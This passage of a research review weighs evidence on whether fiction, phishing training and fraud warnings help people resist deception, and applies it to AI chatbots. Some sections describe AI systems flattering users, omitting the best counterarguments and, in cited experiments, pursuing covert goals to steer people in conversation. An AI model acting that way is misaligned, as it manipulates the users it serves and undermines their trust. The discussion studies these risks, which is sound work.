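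Studies of attitudes towards robots have mostly found the opposite pattern. Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and measured their attitudes with a standard questionnaire. People who had seen more of the films tended to have more positive attitudes. The correlation between the number of films seen and negative attitudes was −0.28, so film-watching accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in these attitudes. Three films with likeable robots, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*, were each weakly linked to positive attitudes. *The Terminator* and *2001* had no significant link in either direction.

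Older people showed a similar pattern. *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds*, by Green, describes a study in which Penn State researchers asked 379 adults aged 60 to 86 to name up to three films with robot characters. Those who recalled more films had more positive attitudes to robots and were more willing to use one. This held even when the robots were threatening, though sympathetic, humanlike robots seemed to have the strongest effect.

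Frightening stories don't seem to put fans off more speculative technologies either. In an online survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024, people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of uploading human minds to computers and of making other planets habitable. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the results imply that near-daily viewers rated their support for mind uploading about 0.9 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than people who rarely watched. Yet some of the best-known stories about mind uploading are frightening, such as an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man keeps uploaded minds as imprisoned servants.

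### Why these studies can't show cause

In all of these surveys, people had chosen which films to watch. Someone who already likes technology is more likely to watch films about robots and to welcome real ones, which would produce a correlation even if the films had no effect. Riek and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and it may be especially serious in their sample. They recruited 132 of their 287 participants at a London event built around a surprise screening of *Blade Runner*, where the audience came in costume and explored film sets beforehand. In the Penn State study, people who named more films may also have been more interested or had better memories.

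Researchers can adjust statistically for these differences, but only for the ones they measured. Causation could also run the other way, with people watching stories about mind uploading because they are already enthusiastic about it.

The surveys could also miss a real effect. Someone who has never seen *The Terminator* probably still knows what it is about from jokes, news articles and conversation. If the film made everyone slightly warier, whether or not they had watched it, comparing heavy and light viewers would show little difference. Every participant in the Penn State study could name at least one robot film, so the study had no unexposed group. These studies give little support to the idea that science fiction makes its fans wary, but they can't rule out an effect on a whole culture.

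Random assignment avoids the problem of people choosing which films they watch. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing thief and his helpful care robot, or a comparison film without robots. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what a care robot could do, by about one point on a five-point scale. The gain was almost the same about two weeks later.

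However, the film did not significantly change whether students intended to use such a robot. The estimated effect immediately afterwards was 0.16 points, with a margin of error of about half a point either way, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Appel and colleagues did find an indirect path from the film to willingness to use a robot. Students with a clearer idea of the robots felt that the robots fitted their values better, and those students were more willing to use one. But only the choice of film was random, so the later steps are correlations with the same weakness as the surveys. The film featured a friendly robot, and Appel and colleagues accept that a story about dangerous technology might have had a more negative effect.

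Non-fiction about AI danger can change some opinions within about an hour. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants read excerpts from articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards they were more negative about AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether the reading changed their views about humans losing control of AI, which is the plot of many of the films. Hou and colleagues compared participants' answers only with their own earlier ones, so some participants may have guessed the study's purpose and responded accordingly. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after the reading, which could account for part of that change.

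The rest of the experiment tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying it "thinks", affected people's views. This wording made little or no difference. Together with Young and Carpenter's result for "killer robots", this suggests that alarming or humanlike wording matters less than the claims a text makes about AI.

These studies measured opinions of weapons, robots and technology. None tested whether people who know such stories are better at resisting a manipulative AI system, and no participant dealt with a chatbot that was trying to mislead them. Opinions are a poor guide to how well someone would resist, because a fan who feels warmly about robots might trust a chatbot too easily, or might know more about AI and spot a trick sooner.

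### Treacherous machines and agreeable chatbots

Even if films do make people wary, it may be of the wrong things. The best-known stories feature open rebellion or a villain whose true nature eventually comes out. Even HAL, which hides its intentions for a while, ends up openly refusing an order, and by then the danger is obvious.

The behaviour that researchers measure in real AI systems is much less dramatic. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong. A chatbot might praise a weak business plan because its training rewarded answers that users liked. Another might give three good arguments for a policy and leave out the best argument against it. The models with covert goals in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments used ordinary conversation to steer people. An AI system can do all of this without hating humanity or wanting to escape.

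This mismatch matters if truth-default theory is right that people need a trigger to become suspicious. Stories can teach them what to watch for, but the signs in famous films include disobedience, a cold voice and an obvious desire for power. A flattering chatbot is obedient and pleasant, and it may have no goal beyond the one its operator or training gave it, so knowing these films would not make its user suspicious. That knowledge could even do harm if people take the absence of sinister signs as evidence that a system is safe.

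This argument is plausible but unproven. Its last step is the most speculative, since none of the film studies tested whether people feel reassured by a machine that doesn't behave like a film villain. The claim that fiction mostly shows rebellion also rests on famous examples. Riek and colleagues sorted their 12 films by whether they portrayed robots positively or negatively, not by whether the robots used force, lies or charm. Researchers would need to count these tactics across a large sample of films to know how common each one is.

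Some films do show subtler manipulation. In *Metropolis* (1927), an inventor makes a robot look like a woman the workers trust, and the robot incites them to a destructive revolt. In *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with a warm and attentive operating system, and learns only late in the story that it is also in love with hundreds of other people. The best counterexample is *Ex Machina* (2014), in which a humanoid robot, Ava, wins the sympathy of Caleb, a young programmer, by appearing vulnerable and attracted to him. He helps her escape, and she leaves him locked in the building. A viewer could learn from this that a machine can be charming because it wants something, and apply that lesson to a chatbot that looks nothing like Ava.

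That would be closer to inoculation than anything in *The Terminator*, because the audience sees a manipulative technique at work and then learns its purpose. But inoculation also includes a rebuttal, and *Ex Machina* offers no method for resisting the technique. Sagarin and colleagues taught students a rule for seeing through advertisements and how to apply it. Viewers of the film have to work out a rule themselves and then remember it when a chatbot compliments them.

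The plot gives another reason for doubt. Caleb knows from the start that Ava is a machine. He rightly suspects her flirting, and even asks her creator whether he programmed it, but he still helps her.

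## Field trials of phishing training at work

Many employers test whether staff who expect deception can resist it. The staff know that fraudulent emails will come, and most have taken a course on how to spot them by signs such as a mismatched sender address or an unexpected demand to log in. The security team sends them fake phishing emails without notice and records who clicks. In embedded phishing training, anyone who clicks is taken to a page that explains the mistake.

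Employees in these trials are much better prepared than film audiences, and the test is more realistic than a laboratory task. Nobody asks them whether an email is honest, so they have to think to question it while doing other work. The trials also record what people do, not just what they believe. Their main weakness is that they usually count only responses to deceptive emails, so a fall in clicks may reflect general wariness rather than a better ability to tell deceptive emails from honest ones.

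### Eight months at a San Diego health system

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, including doctors, nurses and office staff, through eight monthly phishing tests in 2023. They randomly divided the employees into five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked on a link in a test email saw either written tips or an interactive exercise, which was either general or tailored to that email. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page.

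All employees also had to take an annual security course that covered phishing. Those who had finished it within the past month failed the tests about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. Nobody assigned these dates at random, and the comparison would miss a benefit that lasted for years. But earlier studies found that people lose what they learn from such courses within months, so a useful course should have given those who took it recently some advantage.

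Groups given embedded training failed an average of 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a small but statistically significant difference. The lure, which is the story used in an email to get a response, affected failure rates far more.

| Lure | Clicked, control group | Clicked, four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Password reset for a suspended account | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
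| Enrolment for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Change to building evacuation rules | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Change to the dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Change to the vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

About three in ten people fell for the vacation email, with or without training. Training cut clicks on the login email by about two-thirds, but few people fell for that email even without training.

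A gain of 1.7 points protects an employer even less than it sounds, because an attacker may need only one victim. If a phishing email reaches 20 people who each have a 10 percent chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 88 percent. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3 percent, the chance that at least one clicks is still 82 percent.

Over the eight months, the share of employees who had clicked at least once rose from 10 to 56 percent. Hundreds of people avoided the first seven emails and fell for the eighth. Embedded training reaches only people who click, so it could not have helped these employees before then.

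Most of the employees the training did reach hardly looked at it. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Employees completed their first sessions no more often than later ones, so they weren't simply tired of repeated training.

Employees who had completed an interactive exercise had 19 percent lower odds of failing later tests than those who had opened one without finishing it. The exercise may have taught them something, but careful employees are probably more likely both to finish training and to check links. Ho and colleagues reply that if carefulness explained the difference, people who completed the written tips should also have done better than those who didn't, and they did not. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because completing the tips only took a click on a button at the bottom of the page.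 Completing the exercise meant answering every question, so it was probably a stronger sign of carefulness.

### When training backfires

An earlier trial produced a worse result. Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, sent eight simulated emails to each of 14,733 employees of a large company over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for an email. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 times for the other half, and was also more likely to take a dangerous next step, such as entering a password.

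Lain and colleagues suggest that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a follow-up survey, 43 percent of those who remembered the page said seeing it made them feel safe, and 40 percent said the company was protecting them from bad emails. But only 151 employees completed the survey, and their answers can't show that feeling safe caused the extra clicks.

In a second trial, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which part of embedded training makes it effective. They sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Of those who entered their login details on a fake site, some saw a training page, some received an email the next morning saying they had failed a test, and some received neither. Among employees who fell for at least one email, 10 of the 127 who received neither fell for all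 three, compared with 1 of 151 in the training page group and 2 of 136 in the next-day email group.

This time, training did better than nothing. The email worked about as well without teaching anyone how to spot phishing, and its recipients clicked on fewer links than the people who saw the training page. Lain and colleagues conclude that both methods worked by reminding people of the threat. But the email also warned that a second failure would mean mandatory training, and it went to the employee's manager as well. The trial didn't test a reminder without a threat, so fear of embarrassment could explain part of the effect.

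Timing may partly explain why the two trials had different results. The emails in the second trial came a few weeks apart, when a reminder could still be fresh, while those in the first were usually further apart. A reminder that wears off would explain why training didn't help in the first trial, but not why people with training did worse.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, looked for similar harm in a large American university's records of 17 campaigns, which sent 192,840 simulated phishing emails to 19,341 staff. Of those who clicked on one email, 20 percent clicked on the next, compared with 9 percent of those who hadn't clicked. Most of that gap is probably because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for such differences in two ways, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page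 raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

That doesn't show that the training did harm. Everyone who clicked also saw a page, so we can't use the records to separate the effect of the page from that of the click. Someone might also click repeatedly just because they are having a busy few months. Still, Hydari and colleagues think that clicking can embolden people when nothing bad happens and a friendly page appears. Staff who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were slightly more likely to click next time than those who closed it quickly. This fits their explanation and gives no sign that reading the page helped.

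Some designs seem to have avoided the problem. A click raised the chance of another click by about 6.2 percentage points when it was followed by a page with none of the features Hydari and colleagues studied. The increase was only 1.3 points after pages that addressed the emotions or mental shortcuts involved, and practically zero when the page also encouraged people to report suspicious emails. But each page came with its own simulated email, so some of this difference could be due to the emails or the timing. Employers would need to assign different pages at random to know which design works best.

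### Knowing the signs and noticing them in time

After their second trial, Lain and colleagues interviewed 20 employees who had fallen for at least two of the three emails. Almost none had read the training page, often because they were short of time or stopped reading once they realised it was a test. The few who had read it felt they already knew the advice. One correctly described the usual rules for recognising phishing, despite failing all three tests. Others said they had too many emails to look at each one closely. The interviewees were volunteers and may not be typical, but lack of knowledge was clearly not their main problem.

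The wider research on security training shows a similar gap. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) pooled 69 studies. Training improved knowledge, attitudes and other supposed predictors of behaviour by about one standard deviation (d = 1.02), which puts the average trained person ahead of about 85 percent of untrained people. The effect on behaviour itself was much smaller (d = 0.36, 95 percent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.80).

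Prümmer and colleagues conclude from this that current training is clearly unable to change behaviour. Their figures don't justify so strong a claim, because the interval includes both zero and effects large enough to be very useful. The San Diego trial gives a more precise estimate for embedded phishing training. By a standard conversion, its result corresponds to a d of roughly 0.06, about a sixth of the average in the meta-analysis.

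Ho and colleagues think the setting explains much of why earlier results were more favourable than theirs. Volunteers in a laboratory may spend 15 minutes on training material that employees would close in seconds. What people learn also fades. The trade news site Cybersecurity Dive describes a study in which training made people better at telling real emails from fraudulent ones, a skill that click rates can't measure. They were better immediately after the training and four months later, but not after six months.

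If people mostly fail to notice the signs in time, a warning on the email itself should help more than a course. In the 15-month trial, some employees saw a short notice above each simulated phishing email saying that it looked suspicious. They clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 times for an equally large group without the notice. A longer notice that listed the reasons for suspicion was no more effective.

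The drop of nearly two-thirds probably overstates what such notices would achieve in everyday use. The company added them to the simulated emails but not to legitimate emails that its filter classified as suspicious. Employees could therefore learn that a notice meant the email was fake. A real filter would sometimes be wrong, and people might start to ignore its notices.

### The lure matters more than the training

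In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) compared the effect of training with that of the lure's difficulty. They rated difficulty with the Phish Scale, a method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It rates an email as harder to detect if it has few visible warning signs and its story fits the recipient's work. The trial involved 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company, most of whom took mandatory training before receiving one simulated phishing email each.

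The click rate rose from 7.0 percent for easy lures to 8.7 percent for medium ones and 15.0 percent for hard ones. Training made no significant difference to the rate, which was 10.6 percent for people who had watched lectures, 10.4 percent for people who had also done interactive exercises, and 9.8 percent for people without training.

The trial is weaker evidence against training than its size suggests. Only 462 people were in the untrained group, because the company needed most staff to complete their annual training. With a group that small, the difference between trained and untrained people has a margin of error of nearly 3 percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a gain like the 1.7 points in San Diego.

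Training may also have helped with hard lures, as its effect was about 9 points more favourable for hard lures than for easy ones. But probably only about 170 untrained people received a hard lure, and in San Diego, training made little or no difference to how many people fell for the most successful lure.

The results also became less favourable as the evidence grew. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), an earlier poster about roughly 4,000 employees, showed a 37 percent increase in reporting with interactive training compared with no training. In the full trial, 9.9 percent of people with interactive training reported the email, compared with 8.9 percent of those without training, a relative increase of about 11 percent that wasn't statistically significant.

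A lure's fit with the recipient's work may matter more than its visible mistakes. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, sent 31 different lures to employees of 20 companies. The most successful lure fooled 36 percent of recipients. It told them that someone had mentioned them in Jira, a project management program. A fake delivery notice fooled nobody. Emails that seemed to come from inside the company or appealed to people's helpfulness worked somewhat better than others, while urgency and authority made no detectable difference.

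Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested 26 warning signs of five types on more than 50,000 Walmart employees. Preliminary survey results suggest that people were about equally likely to click regardless of which type of sign an email contained. If that holds up, teaching staff to look for one type of sign instead of another won't help much. Criminals who use AI to write their emails can also avoid many obvious mistakes.

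Attackers choose the lure, which gives them an advantage that training can't easily remove. An employer's click rate is also a poor measure of safety, because it depends on which lures the security team chooses for its tests. The team can reach a target of 2 percent by sending emails that hardly anyone would fall for, and a drop from one month to the next may only mean that the second email was easier to spot.

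### The case for training

Tóth and colleagues found a large improvement. Over 1,300 employees received up to ten simulated emails each during 2024, and anyone who failed had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5 percent in January to an average of 4.2 percent in the last three months of the year. Mandatory training may be more effective than a training page that people can close, and this study is among the better evidence for that.

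But the study had no untrained group, and the lures changed from month to month, so easier lures could explain part of the fall in failures. Tóth and colleagues also emphasise that about 70 percent of people who failed once never failed again. That would be unsurprising even if the training had no effect. The study's average failure rate was 5.1 percent per email. If everyone had that same chance of failing each of ten emails, about 78 percent of those who failed at all would fail only once.

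The best argument for involving employees is that they can protect each other. In the 15-month trial, the company added a button for reporting suspicious emails, and staff used it throughout. About a tenth of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes, and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing email reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, 8 to 25 of them would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. The security team could then block the email before most people opened it.

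This defence doesn't require every employee to be good at spotting phishing, and false alarms do little harm. About half of the 7,191 real emails that staff reported were harmless, but automated checks dealt with most of them, leaving the security team only one or two a day. A company can therefore encourage staff to report anything that looks odd, which would be poor advice if each false alarm meant losing an important message.

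Employees may not report a phishing email until someone has clicked on it. In the trial by Rozema and Davis, the first report came before the first click for only 9 of the 17 lures that were both reported and clicked. Training didn't significantly improve this timing or the share of people who reported. Ho and colleagues didn't study reporting, so their trial can't rule out that training improved it. At Walmart, 17 percent of employees reported the simulated email and 7 percent clicked on it. These figures are encouraging but don't show how much training contributed.

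These trials compared more training with less, so they don't show how training compares with none. Employees in the San Diego control group still took the annual course, and the Swiss company had trained its staff for years. A first course might help people who know nothing about phishing more than another page helps people who have already heard the advice. Since so few people read the pages, the trials are also stronger evidence about how employers deliver training than about what people could learn from better teaching.

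Missing participants can also distort a trial. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends that researchers publish a diagram showing how many people they assigned to each group, how many they analysed and why the rest dropped out. Rozema and Davis analysed only the 89 percent of employees who completed the trial. The completion rate was similar in every group, which makes serious bias less likely, but the people who didn't finish may have been the least careful.

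### What carries over to conversations with AI

Phishing trials give good reason to doubt that people will remember a general warning when they need it. Someone asking a chatbot to compare mortgages is thinking about mortgages, much as an employee reading about a new vacation policy is thinking about vacation. If a recent security course makes no detectable difference to whether employees click on phishing links, a film seen years ago probably doesn't make people much more suspicious either.

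However, the trials don't show that a general expectation of phishing is useless. Practically every employee already knew about phishing, so the trials could measure only what training added to that knowledge. Most people ignored most of the emails, and some may have done so because they had learned years earlier that such emails exist.

If a friendly training page makes clicking feel safe, hundreds of pleasant conversations with a chatbot might also make people less wary of it. Some of that added trust would be justified, because most of those conversations really are harmless.

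The success of warnings on individual emails suggests that a notice inside a conversation would work better than a course taken months earlier. But an email filter has something specific to detect, such as a link that leads to the wrong website. A chatbot that leaves out the best argument against a policy may give no such sign, and every sentence it writes may be true. Opinions can also shift a little with each reply, so there may be no single act, like a click, that a warning could prevent.

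The email trials may also make people look more vulnerable than they would be in a conversation. The emails interrupted busy employees, who had little personally at stake because the account belonged to their employer. A person who asks a chatbot about their own health or savings may pay closer attention. But they also chose to ask for its help, and the chatbot can respond to any doubts they express.

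Of the protections against phishing, reporting is the hardest to apply to AI deception. Hundreds of employees may receive the same phishing email, so one person who becomes suspicious and reports it can protect the rest. A chatbot can give each user a different answer in private, where no colleague can see it and report it.

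## Trials of fraud warnings and awareness campaigns

Office workers who click on phishing emails mostly put their employer at risk. Other kinds of fraud take people's own savings, and nobody can require the potential victims to take training. Banks, charities and governments can instead warn people individually, for example by phone, or send everyone the same message. Individual warnings have reduced susceptibility in several trials, though the benefit often fades. There is much less evidence that mass messages prevent fraud.

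### Phone calls to people at risk

In 2003 the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of an American organisation for older people, tested warnings on people whose names were on call sheets that the FBI had seized from fraudsters. Volunteers reached 119 of them by phone. They warned a random subset about telemarketing fraud and asked the rest about television shows. Within five days, each person got another call with a fraudulent sales pitch. The warning significantly reduced susceptibility, according to *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024).

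The content of AARP's warnings also mattered, according to *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), by an advisory group to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). People who made their own plan for getting off the phone responded less to a later pitch, but telling people to picture someone in a black ski mask at the door asking for money did not help.

Scheibe and colleagues ran a larger test, published in 2014, with 895 people whom the US Postal Inspection Service had identified as fraud victims. Volunteers phoned them and either warned them about the scam that the researchers would later imitate, warned them about a different scam, or asked them about television. According to *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* (Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues, 2020), Scheibe's team chose the participants without asking for their consent. The participants therefore had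 no reason to expect a test.

Two or four weeks later, a research assistant called participants to say that they qualified for a federal stimulus grant and that a company would help them apply for a fee of $279. Participants only had to agree to receive a package containing information and an invoice, whereas a real fraudster would have asked for a bank account number.

In the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, both warnings made people less likely to accept without reservation. More people refused outright after the warning about the same scam, while more people accepted but sounded sceptical after the warning about a different scam. Some of these sceptical people had apparently become suspicious but were still unwilling to refuse.

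The warning about the same scam worked after two weeks but not after four, while the warning about a different scam still worked after four. This is surprising because the first warning was more relevant. The FTC's advisory group found limited evidence that people remember the gist of a warning longer than its details, which may explain the result. Someone warned about fake grants may learn a fact about grants and then forget it. A warning about another scam helps only if the person draws a broader lesson from it, such as that strangers who phone with an offer may be lying, and that lesson may last longer.

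The difference could also be due to chance. Dividing 895 people among three kinds of call and two delays leaves only about 150 in each group. With groups this small, only one of the two warnings can have a statistically significant effect after four weeks even if both effects are nearly the same size.

Neither telephone study included a genuine offer, so we can't tell whether the warnings helped people tell fraudulent offers from genuine ones or made them refuse everyone. This may not matter much for unexpected sales calls, because people lose little by hanging up on an honest salesperson.

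### Lessons that fade without a reminder

Refusing every offer is more costly with investments, because people too frightened to invest may have less money in retirement. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues therefore tested people on both fraudulent and legitimate offers in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (2021). In May 2019, 1,976 American adults watched a three-minute video about investment fraud, read the same information as text, or received no lesson. The lesson covered five techniques, including promises of exorbitant returns and false urgency.

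Participants then rated how likely they would be to invest in three offers, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (extremely). Two were adapted from real fraudulent pitches, and the third came word for word from a large brokerage firm. Three months later, half of those who had received a lesson got it again in the other format. Six months after the first session, everyone rated the same offers and some new ones.

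| Group | Fraudulent offers, at once | Genuine offer, at once | Fraudulent offers, six months | Genuine offers, six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Text only | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 4.5–4.8 |
| Video only | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 4.5–4.8 |
| Lesson and reminder | – | – | 5.2 | 4.6 |

At first, the lessons cut interest in the fraudulent offers by about 40 percent. Interest in the genuine offer fell much less, so most of the change came from better discernment. Six months later, a single lesson no longer made a detectable difference. Participants who had received the reminder were still about a tenth less interested in the fraudulent offers than the control group, with no significant drop in interest in the genuine ones. On a test of how to check an investment, 43 percent of the control group answered all five questions correctly, and the share was 9 percentage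 points higher among participants who had received the reminder.

The lasting benefit was modest. Even people who had received the reminder were more interested in the fraudulent offers than the genuine ones. The reminder had little effect on the third of participants with the lowest scores on cognitive tests. In that third, people who had only read the text saw less risk of losing money on the fraudulent offers than the control group did. Burke and colleagues measured what people said they would do, with no money at stake.

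### Better knowledge without better judgement

In an experiment in Nigeria, people learned more about fraud but did not get better at judging messages. Byrne, Putman and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud*, recruited 780 people in and around Zaria, most of them small-business owners, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group got no warning, one got a general warning, one learned seven signs of fraud, and one learned the same signs with examples. Everyone then judged 20 fictional messages, half of which represented genuine ones.

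None of the three treatments improved accuracy. The estimated effects were losses of 0.1 to 1 percentage points. Byrne and colleagues caution that the study could have missed small effects, but the margins of error make a gain of more than about 2.5 points unlikely. The group that saw examples was about 5 points worse at recognising genuine messages, a borderline result, and about 3 points better at recognising fraudulent ones, which could easily be due to chance. The examples seem to have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling the two apart. Byrne and colleagues cite a study in Kenya with a similar result, where fraud education made people more sceptical of messages, including genuine ones, but no better at detecting fraud.

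In a phone quiz four weeks after the lessons, those who had received any of the treatments gave about 15 percent more correct answers about the signs of fraud. The two groups that had learned the signs were more confident in their judgements straight after the lesson, but no more accurate. Those who had learned the signs without examples came to trust digital financial services more. That could help them if they had been avoiding honest services out of fear, but it could also make them easier to deceive.

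The American lessons may have looked more effective partly because the control groups had different tasks. Burke and colleagues asked people how likely they were to invest, so those without a lesson might never have thought of fraud. In Nigeria, even the control group had to decide whether each message was fraudulent, which Byrne and colleagues acknowledge was itself a kind of warning. If a lesson works mainly by making people consider fraud, it will add little when they have already been asked to look for it.

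Practice may help people spot scams where a list of warning signs does not. *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, describes a study in which more than 1,000 people took one of four online courses about scammers who impersonate trusted organisations. The only course that worked had people read and judge simulated scam emails, a method close to inoculation.

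### A Danish bank's message to its clients

All these participants received a warning or lesson directly, whereas a mass campaign has to compete for people's attention. Organisers often measure whether people noticed the campaign instead of whether they lost less money. Jensen and colleagues describe a month-long campaign in Australia and New Zealand that distributed 282,000 flyers. The campaign raised awareness and increased reporting of fraud, but its evaluation provided little evidence on whether it prevented any.

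Jensen and colleagues studied whether a warning affected fraud itself. In late September 2020, the Danish bank Spar Nord sent a message through its online banking portal to clients over 40. It warned that criminals were phoning people and pretending to be from the bank, the tax authorities or the police. It told clients to hang up if a caller asked for personal information, such as the code for their national digital login, and then call the bank.

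The study covered 247 clients with a known fraud case in the six months before or after the message, and 1,200 randomly chosen clients without one. In 149 of the 247 cases, criminals obtained login details by phone, the main danger the message described.

The first method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in fraud among people who received the warning with the change among people who didn't. Fraud might have risen anyway, so the second group is used to estimate what would have happened without the warning. The published estimates imply the following numbers of victims.

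| Clients | Victims in the six months before | Victims in the six months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group without the warning | 19 | 29 | +53% |
| Group with the warning | 83 | 116 | +40% |

If fraud had grown by 53 percent in both groups, the group with the warning would have had about 127 victims. It had 116, which is 11 fewer, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. By a rough calculation, the numbers are compatible with anything from half as much fraud as expected to about 75 percent more. The comparison also assumes that fraud would have grown at the same rate in both groups, which could be wrong if criminals started focusing on older people during the pandemic.

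Jensen and colleagues' main models are harder to interpret. They are meant to give ordinary clients extra weight, because the study sampled only a small share of them. But victims are coded as 1 and everyone else as 0, and the reported baseline rate is 1.00, which would mean that practically every client was a victim. The estimates match what would happen if the extra weight had gone to the victims by mistake. The numbers in the table come from the unweighted models, which avoid this problem and also show no significant effect.

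The second method, regression discontinuity, uses the age limit. People of 39 and 41 should be about equally likely to fall for fraud, but mostly the older ones received the message. Risk may change gradually with age, so Jensen and colleagues fitted a trend on each side of 40 and looked for a sudden drop where the warnings begin. They found no significant drop. However, few victims were close to 40, so they had to include everyone from 23 to 57, which still gave them only 37 victims. The average loss per case didn't change significantly after the message either.

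Jensen and colleagues conclude that the campaign had little effect, but their results are too imprecise to show that. They also don't know how many clients opened the message. If a quarter of clients read it and it halved those clients' risk, fraud would fall by only about an eighth, and this study would almost certainly have missed a drop that small. Such a drop would still be worthwhile, because the message costs almost nothing to send. The results do make it unlikely that the message prevented most of the fraud.

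### When the impersonated bank sends the warning

One of Spar Nord's fraud experts told Jensen and colleagues that there was "something weird" about messages in which the bank told clients not to trust callers who say they are from the bank. Clients had to trust the bank to take that advice. Those who trust it most may be the most likely to follow the warning, but also to believe a caller who sounds like a bank employee. A fraudster could mention the warning to seem more genuine, or send a copy with a different phone number.

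The bank's advice partly avoids this problem because clients don't have to judge whether the caller is honest. They can hang up on anyone who asks for a code and then call the bank themselves. If the caller was a genuine employee, this just delays the conversation by a few minutes. But the rule works only if clients remember it during the call and find the bank's number somewhere the caller doesn't control.

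Companies that warn users about their own chatbots face a similar difficulty. A chatbot that admits it can make mistakes may seem more honest, so users may check its answers less. Checking important claims elsewhere would be the users' equivalent of calling the bank back.

### Warnings at the moment of payment

A bank can also show a warning when a customer is about to send money, so the customer doesn't have to remember it. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca tested this with a mock banking app in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (2023). Almost 9,000 British adults completed three payment tasks, one of them fraudulent, and had an incentive to make the genuine payments and avoid the fraudulent one. The tasks included buying a laptop from an online seller and paying an overdue tax bill.

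| Version of the app | Made the fraudulent payment | Genuine payments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Standard warnings, with prominent buttons to cancel, postpone or call the bank | 10% | 43% |
| Warnings mainly for risky payments, with the same buttons | 4% | 50% |

Messages about how much money people could lose reduced the share of participants who made fraudulent payments by only 18 percent, to about 18 percent. The messages stopped working by the third task, perhaps because people had got used to them, while the buttons worked even better on the third task than on the first. The buttons gave suspicious people an easy way to back out, which some of Scheibe's sceptical participants may have lacked.

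The buttons alone also stopped many genuine payments. Combining them with targeted warnings worked better. If we count every payment not made as a judgement that it was fraudulent, d′ rose from about 0.9 with the standard app to about 1.8. But much of that ability to tell fraudulent payments from genuine ones came from the app, which flagged payments as risky. Even its less accurate version missed no fraudulent payments and only flagged some genuine ones by mistake, whereas a real bank's system would miss some fraud.

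Fraud is also much rarer outside the experiment. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent and people behaved as they did in the study, the best version would stop nearly 400 additional genuine payments for each additional fraud it stopped. That probably overstates the harm, because participants knew that some payments might be fraudulent, and a real system would flag fewer payments. Many people would presumably also complete a postponed payment later.

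Unlike many real victims, participants in this experiment had no fraudster on the phone. Some real victims have paid despite a warning. Among the victims interviewed for *Mental States*, 53 percent had seen a warning from the payment platform and 35 percent had skipped it, though judging by the percentages there were probably only about 17 interviewees. Some thought the warning was a general notice that didn't apply to them, or a fault in the platform. Some asked the scammer about it. The FTC's advisory group also describes people who saw warning signs in the shop but still bought gift cards for scammers, because the scammers had coached them to ignore the signs.

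Warnings that seem to concern a particular payment may be harder to dismiss. The advisory group cites an experiment on a real payment platform in which people were more likely to ignore a generic warning than a message saying that the current transaction was probably deceptive.

The more successful warnings were personal, recent or repeated, and tied to a decision that people were about to make. Most had several of these features, so the trials can't show how much each one contributes. Burke and colleagues give the clearest evidence for repetition, because they chose at random who received a reminder. Akesson and colleagues give the clearest evidence for offering people an easy way to back out as they decide.

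## Records of real scams: what victims knew and how the scams changed

Most of the scams in those trials were imitations. Records of real scams show what criminals try and how much people lose. But the people who knew about a scam beforehand weren't chosen at random, so it is much harder to tell whether that knowledge protected them.

### What targets knew beforehand

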